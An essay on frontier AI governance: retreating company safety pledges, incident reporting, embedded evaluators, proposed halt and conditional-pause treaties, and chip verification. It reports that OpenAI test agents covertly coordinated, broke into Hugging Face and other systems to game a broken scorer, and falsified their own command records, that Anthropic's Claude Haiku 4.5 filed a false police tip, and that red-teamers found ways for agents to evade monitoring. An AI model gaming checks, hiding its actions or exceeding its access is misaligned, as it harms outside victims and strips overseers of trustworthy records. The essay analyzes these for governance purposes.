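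Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version allowed Anthropic to relax its rules only in an extreme emergency, but the second let it do so whenever a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also describe a perverse incentive not to admit crossing a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had written that its newest model did not reach one such threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached it.

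Anthropic also added some duties. It now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to call for outside review of those reports. Williams and Freund came round to a fairly favourable view because they think an honest statement is better than a promise the company would not keep, but they note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers are harsher. They think Anthropic broke its word and ask why anyone else should now make such a commitment.

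The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, and that some of the four companies had made theirs conditional on what competitors do. If every company promises restraint only while its rivals show it, the least careful company can free all the others from their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that companies began weakening their commitments before governments had put anything durable in place.

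The main evidence that companies do keep their commitments came in August 2026. OpenAI had found signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might be a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

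Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing at this threshold, and that the company had never before paused development for safety. The commitment probably influenced the decision, but it is hard to say how much, because the attack alone gave OpenAI good reason to stop, and OpenAI decided for itself that the threshold might apply and when to resume. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating and described the safeguards for releasing the model. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for these assessments in July, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI disputes the report.

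### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The fullest outside account of the July attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written to themselves and to each other. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

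Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Some also learned to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Investigators who rely on agents' records after an incident would therefore need copies that the agents cannot alter. This might include governments using the US–China incident channel.

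It is hard to name a promise that OpenAI clearly broke. The White House commitment on testing covers major public releases, and these agents were running in a test. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks across a model's whole life, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, which did not include every test in which models used tools. The promises are as much at fault as the company, because they let a company suffer a serious loss of control and still claim that it kept its word.

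The audits did somewhat better. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, five weeks before the attack, and had already advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before that use became widespread. But the institute's index also ranked OpenAI first of the nine companies for risk assessment, so a reader who looked only at the grades would have worried about other companies first.

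Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had such an incident. In July, during a test, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police marked the tip as spam, but it took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident.

### What a shared reporting duty would have changed

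Australia's Medicare portal was breached in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI had promised the White House that it would work towards sharing information about safety risks with governments, but the promise did not specify a deadline or which governments.

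The EU code gives a company five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. If a similar binding rule had covered Australia, and if OpenAI had noticed the breach when it happened, the Australian government would have known about it in June or early July. Its officials could have checked the portal. Other governments and companies could also have learned, before the attack on Hugging Face began, that OpenAI's agents were getting into outside systems.

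The EU reporting deadline starts when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, so the duty to report doesn't cover incidents that nobody has noticed. According to Forlini, OpenAI's agents left each other secret notes for months without the staff's knowledge. METR therefore wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers, as The Decoder reports. Without such logs, a reporting law would mostly reveal incidents that the victims had discovered themselves.

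Companies report incidents to Brussels under the EU code and to a state office under Californian law, so Australia would not automatically have been told under either. A shared reporting duty would have to require the company, or the first government to learn of a breach, to warn the affected country. It would also need a threshold low enough to cover breaches with minor effects.

A five-day deadline would have been too slow to stop the attack on Hugging Face once it had begun, because most of the activity was over within three days. The deadline would have helped afterwards. Forlini reports that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI had not named by mid-August.

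A legal duty on all developers to report would also stop open companies from looking worse than rivals that keep quiet. METR knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators next time, and says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions but not its conclusions.

### Assessors inside the companies

Since October 2026, both companies have given outsiders more regular access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff now have access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

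These terms are better than the summer's, which let OpenAI redact any non-public information from METR's report beyond the general scope and terms of the work. There is already some evidence that access leads to changes. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test in which two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and found that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

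Anthropic compares its METR assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and they can call on a regulator with the power to punish. METR accepts no payment from OpenAI for its assessments, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models in the July investigation. It still depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses. The developers that most need examination, such as those with an F from the Future of Life Institute, are probably the least likely to invite assessors in.

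### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Senior executives were among the signatories (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to the petition.

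Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signatories turned to Washington because no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. The companies' position resembles the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm would hold back if it could expect its rival to do the same. But signing a petition requires very little of an employee, and the companies kept competing after it appeared.

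OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing one.

Such a limit needs a measure, and Pachocki proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2, so a lower number means better prediction. Perplexity has some appeal for a treaty or pact because it is a single number that any developer can calculate.

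Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its text prediction. Companies would then compete in whatever the agreement did not count, as navies did in cruisers after the Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships.

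The exchange is still encouraging for gradualists, because two competitors are arguing in public about how to measure a limit and one has provided data to help, though neither has accepted a limit yet. An agreement would also need someone to check the figures. It would have to include Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, or at least give the others reason to think those companies could not overtake them. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products unless a government approves.

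### Whether pledges delay law or prepare it

Critics argue that voluntary promises let politicians put off legislation. The timing in the United States is consistent with this, since the White House obtained commitments from AI companies in 2023 and Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute finds that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI take positions on legislation that do not match their reassuring public statements. But Congress has been slow to regulate technology for decades, with and without pledges, so the pledges may have had little to do with the delay.

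There is better evidence that the promises shaped later rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks like those that companies first wrote voluntarily, and the EU code requires its signatories to submit one. Anthropic has an interest in claiming some credit for this, but Williams and Freund also describe the company frameworks as a foundation for all three. Because companies had already written such frameworks, it was harder for them to argue that the requirement could not be met.

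Laws that hold companies to their own commitments can be as weak as those commitments. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Even the maximum fine is small for these companies. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation of the July attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

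In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure, followed a year later. The governor's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest models regardless of their use, not that voluntary promises were enough. So although the sequence looks like voluntary promises displacing a stricter law, his stated reason doesn't support that reading.

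The EU code addresses vague promises more directly, because it specifies what a safety framework must contain and has the AI Office judge whether a company's version is good enough. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, so it is too early to know whether companies will keep promises better when a regulator can punish them.

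## Whether gradual steps can keep up with advanced AI

Fines may make AI companies keep their promises more reliably over the next several years, but the strongest critics of gradualism doubt that the world has that long. They worry most about superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, which several companies are trying to build. If AI systems learn to do AI research, each generation could help design the next, and advances that once took years might take months.

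Institutions that start weak usually improve by learning from failures. The IAEA reformed its inspections after missing Iraq's secret nuclear work, and it had time to do so because Iraq had not finished a bomb. Critics argue that nobody would get a second try with a superintelligent system that escaped human control, so an effective rule would have to be in force before anyone trained the system.

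### Four possible futures

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, develop this argument by comparing four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and they think that superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. Their scenarios are:

- Off Switch and Halt, in which governments build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and then use them, perhaps for decades
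- US National Project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI first and takes control of its development worldwide
- Light-Touch, in which private companies carry on with little government interference
- Threat of Sabotage, in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
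| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher think it is too much to expect a national project to stay ahead of other countries, keep its models from terrorists, avoid a war, control its own systems and prevent its leaders from seizing power. They see no credible way for Light-Touch to last, because governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. Until then, companies would publish increasingly capable models, and defences against some threats, such as biological weapons, might never catch up. Threat of Sabotage needs security tight enough to keep out terrorists but loose enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere.

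The remaining option is the halt, which they admit would be hard to achieve and would delay the benefits of AI. It is also an incomplete strategy, since people would still have to decide how to end it. But they argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want the ability to order one.

Studies like this can identify unstated conditions that a plan depends on, as this one does for sabotage, but they cannot show how likely each future is. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers, and the low ratings apply to a halt that governments have already managed to set up. A government choosing a policy also has to consider the chance that efforts to set up a halt will fail.

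Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 40% on the present course, 30% with gradual steps and 5% with a working halt. A government that works only for a halt, and has a one in ten chance of getting it, faces a 36.5% risk, which is higher than the 30% with gradual steps. Working for a halt carries the lower risk only if the chance of success is above about 29%.

The four scenarios also leave out what most gradualists want, which is a growing set of binding national rules, shared inspections and agreements between rivals. By December 2026 the EU could fine frontier developers, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of incidents, so the world had already moved slightly away from Light-Touch without adopting any of the other three scenarios.

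### A treaty to halt the largest training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute have also drafted a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council and would lead a coalition meant to include nearly every state. Neither country could achieve a halt alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

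The treaty would limit the number of computing operations that anyone may use to train a model:

- above 10²⁴ operations, it would ban training
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring
- below 10²², they could do as they liked

The ban would start at 10²⁴ training operations, a tenth of the threshold for the EU AI Act's extra duties. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build systems for narrow purposes such as driving cars.

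Training needs specialised chips, so inspectors would track them. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, close to its practical maximum, 16 would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden set of chips that size would pose little threat at first.

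But researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, so after three years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in under a month. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a single discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress. They therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, though they normally consider such bans a bad idea.

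Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing scientists, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research, because inspectors would then also have to watch what people do with existing models.

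Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want to stop development before anyone trains such a system, or one that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Given OpenAI's critical rating for Astra, it may already be too late to rely on training limits alone, at least for cyberattacks. This supports the critics' warning about delay, but it also means the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would now need more intrusive controls than they planned.

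If a country refused to stop, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt the work. This is hard to reconcile with a low risk of war, especially if the country had nuclear weapons. Force can also disrupt the inspections it is meant to support, as it did in Iran.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks of the treaty: the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers over researchers. They answer the last objection by arguing that without the treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence.

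They also argue that governments should refuse to accept even a 10% chance of human extinction, roughly the risk many experts estimate. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These numbers are guesses about something that has never happened, but they are still good grounds for taking the danger seriously. They do not show how much a particular treaty would reduce it.

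### Military AI and the limits of a regime complex

Another objection is that gradual institutions may grow only where the danger is smaller. Max (2025) argues in *High vs. Low AGI* that overlapping institutions can govern commercial AI because regulators, engineers and researchers meet often and work on specific problems. But governments build strategic AI in secret, to use against each other. NATO's programmes and China's do not form a regime complex, because they have opposite purposes and neither side lets the other check its work. Max therefore predicts "fragmented coexistence", in which safety standards for products steadily advance while a military race continues uncontrolled.

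The record so far partly fits this prediction. Regulators have agreed on rules for driverless cars, while talks on autonomous weapons have stalled. The Council of Europe's convention and the UN's Global Dialogue both leave out military AI. If the worst dangers come from military systems, even successful rules for commercial AI would not cover them.

But commercial and military AI are hard to separate. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so limits on what those companies train would affect the armed forces too. Rivals have also sometimes verified limits on their most dangerous weapons, as when American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988.

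Max also expects ordinary cooperation to survive strategic conflict, citing the EU's continued trade in Russian gas. But the EU cut Russia's share of its gas imports from about 45% in 2021, the year before Russia invaded Ukraine, to 19% in 2024. Cooperation on commercial AI may also be less secure than Max suggests, since governments already treat advanced chips as a matter of national security rather than ordinary trade.

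### How long agreements take

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median predictions for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. The table compares these dates with when an AI agreement would be complete if work on it began in January 2027 and took as long as each of several earlier agreements did.

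| Agreement or AI forecast | Time to enter into force | Date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on early notice of nuclear accidents | 6 months after Chernobyl | July 2027 |
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | – | March 2028 |
| New START | 21 months from the first talks | Autumn 2028 |
| Montreal Protocol | 25 months from the first talks | Early 2029 |
| Expert medians for automated AI research | – | 2028–2033 |
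| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 4½ years from the first US draft | Mid-2031 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 17 years from the first working group | 2044 |

Only the accident convention would beat OpenAI's target, and it merely required states to warn each other. The table also makes diplomacy look better than it is, because it leaves out negotiations that failed. A treaty can also enter into force before its inspections work. The IAEA did not have its model agreement for inspecting members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until more than 13 years after the agency was founded.

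But the fast agreements came quickly because they built on earlier texts. New START reused definitions and inspection methods from a treaty signed in 1991, and the accident convention and the Montreal Protocol grew out of weaker texts. This is some of the best evidence for gradualism, since a government that expects to need a treaty quickly has good reason to start work on its parts now. States can also pause an activity before they sign any agreement, as in the nuclear testing pause of 1958 to 1961.

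The AI dates are uncertain too. Companies may miss their targets, and automated research might speed up progress less than people expect. But some dangers may come sooner. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. If he is right, no treaty in the table would have arrived in time, and any protection would have to come from companies and national governments.

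Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for a halt did not yet exist. Support for slowing down has grown since then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest American laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Days later he unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department for AI, as Maura Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

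The public may be sympathetic to slowing AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% that it was too slow. But wanting slower development falls far short of wanting a decades-long ban on research. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles even to a slowdown.

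### From national rules to an IAEA for AI

Gradualists reply that a strong system can grow out of national regulation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes how each part of such a system might develop.

National regulators would first ask companies for a risk assessment before very large training runs. Later they might require permission, as they do for rocket launches. They would also demand better protection against theft. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Regulators would then audit data centres and decide whether a finished model was safe enough to release.

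An international AI agency would bring the national rules into line with each other. Like the IAEA, it would both promote the technology and check how countries use it. Belfield expects it to grow in five phases:

1. Safety institutes test the newest models.
2. They set up ways to share data and work together.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at the AI summits.
4. The agency checks compliance from a distance.
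5. It tries out inspections of data centres.

An agreement on chips would give countries a reason to join the agency, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them a reason to accept the IAEA. The agreement's members would sell the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found to comply. Six companies could supply enough information to start a register of who owns these chips. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access to chips would work because they go out of date quickly, so a country can't rely on a stockpile.

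Critics of an IAEA for AI say that software is intangible and that countries don't agree on the danger. Belfield answers that the largest training runs need huge, visible data centres, and that testing will show how dangerous the models are. The supply of advanced chips is also more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

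Belfield admits that the whole plan may take years or decades. So far, institutes have tested models and run joint exercises, which covers the first phase and part of the second. Governments said in Seoul that they would work on common risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but they have not agreed on any, and the summits have since largely turned to other subjects. Belfield also assumes that an agency would probably begin without China, because of American fears of spying and Chinese anger over chip controls. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to start, but it would exclude one of the two countries that matter most.

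### A treaty with a conditional pause

A treaty could also allow development to continue until tests reveal an unacceptable risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes one. Safety institutes would examine every model above a set computation threshold during its training, with access to its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models and would have to include the United States and China.

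This asks much less of governments than a halt does, but it depends on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to make tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test of dangerous ability, but not necessarily dangerous if it passes. For example, a model may answer biology questions very well and still be little help to a beginner trying to make a weapon. Righetti would rather run a trial with real beginners, because governments would find its results much harder to dismiss.

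Others would make developers prove that their models are safe. When the evidence is unclear, as it often will be, a model can go ahead if inspectors have to prove danger but must wait if developers have to prove safety. Putting the burden on developers therefore makes the conditional treaty work more like a halt.

The institutes would also need the power to insist on access, and China would have to work with them. But governments can make some preparations without a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues want them to start with security audits, incident reports and a requirement that cloud companies know who is renting large amounts of computing power.

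### What outsiders can check

All these plans depend on verification. Governments can do some of it from their own territory or from space, but answering the most important questions requires access to another country's buildings and people.

| What a government wants to know | How it could find out | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellites, heat images, power use | None |
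| Who has bought advanced chips | Sales reports, customs and bank records | Help from exporting countries |
| Whether chips enter or leave a site | Shared cameras at fences and gates | The edge of the site |
| Whether chips are training a new model | Inspectors, or secure hardware in the chips | The chips themselves |
| Whether scientists are doing banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | The scientists |

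Scholefield and colleagues regard customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method, followed by satellites, inspections and finally special hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates monitoring the edge of a site as highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras, and because American and Soviet inspectors once watched factory gates in a similar way. Cameras inside data centres are also common, but an inspecting country would probably want to install its own.

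Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could help to prove where the chip is. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the server gets a reply within that time, the chip must be less than about 100 kilometres away. The chip would need a secret key that nobody could copy, and engineers would have to build this into new chips or add it to old ones.

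It is much harder to learn what a chip is doing. A data centre's power use gives some clues, but they are difficult to interpret if the centre contains both old and new chips or also does other work. The full 2025 draft of the halt treaty would let inspectors restrict how chips operate, for example by limiting the numerical precision of their calculations, so that inspectors could tell AI from other work. It also gives countries a reason to accept supervision, because those that do may keep using their chips for permitted purposes.

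Stricter limits on training runs require more intrusive checks. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 12,000 H100s for 100 days, and a satellite has a reasonable chance of spotting the building and its cooling equipment. Over the same period, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes only about 120 chips, which fit in an ordinary server room. Governments could therefore rely heavily on outside monitoring to enforce a loose limit on the largest runs, but the stricter limit that Scher and colleagues want needs a nearly complete record of the world's chips and inspectors who can check them in person.

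Before agreeing on any limit, governments could trace chips already sold, test inspection methods at home and require chipmakers to report sales. Scher and colleagues warn that each year of delay adds more chips to find and more chances to hide them.

### Disagreements about facts and about strategy

Some of the dispute is about facts. Belfield's plan is probably too slow if automated research is two years away and leads quickly to superintelligence, but if it is twenty years away, the world has time to build inspections much as it did for nuclear material. People also disagree about the danger. MIRI's researchers expect extinction by default, while Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Pilot inspections could settle part of the argument over verification fairly soon, but the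 argument over superintelligence may last until someone builds it.

The sides could agree on all of these facts and still choose different strategies. They may disagree about whether to set limits before anyone can show that a model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Supporters of a conditional treaty would accept more of that risk to keep more of the benefits. The sides may also disagree about whether early steps make a halt easier or give governments an excuse to avoid one. The earlier break-even calculation can express this disagreement in years but cannot resolve it. People who expect governments to act only after a disaster may also prefer to have a full treaty drafted in advance.

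Both sides nevertheless recommend many of the same first steps. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and move to a full halt as political support grows, though most gradualists have not accepted a halt as the goal.

Writers split differently over how to deal with China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. Wagman (2026) thinks, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that a pact could work without trust if both countries agreed on warning signs and on brakes that each could enforce. Belfield's chip agreement would rely on outside pressure, while the halt treaty would make China one of its two leaders. A government could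 prepare the same inspections for either plan, but it would have to decide whether to use its control over chips to keep China behind or to bargain for a limit on both countries.
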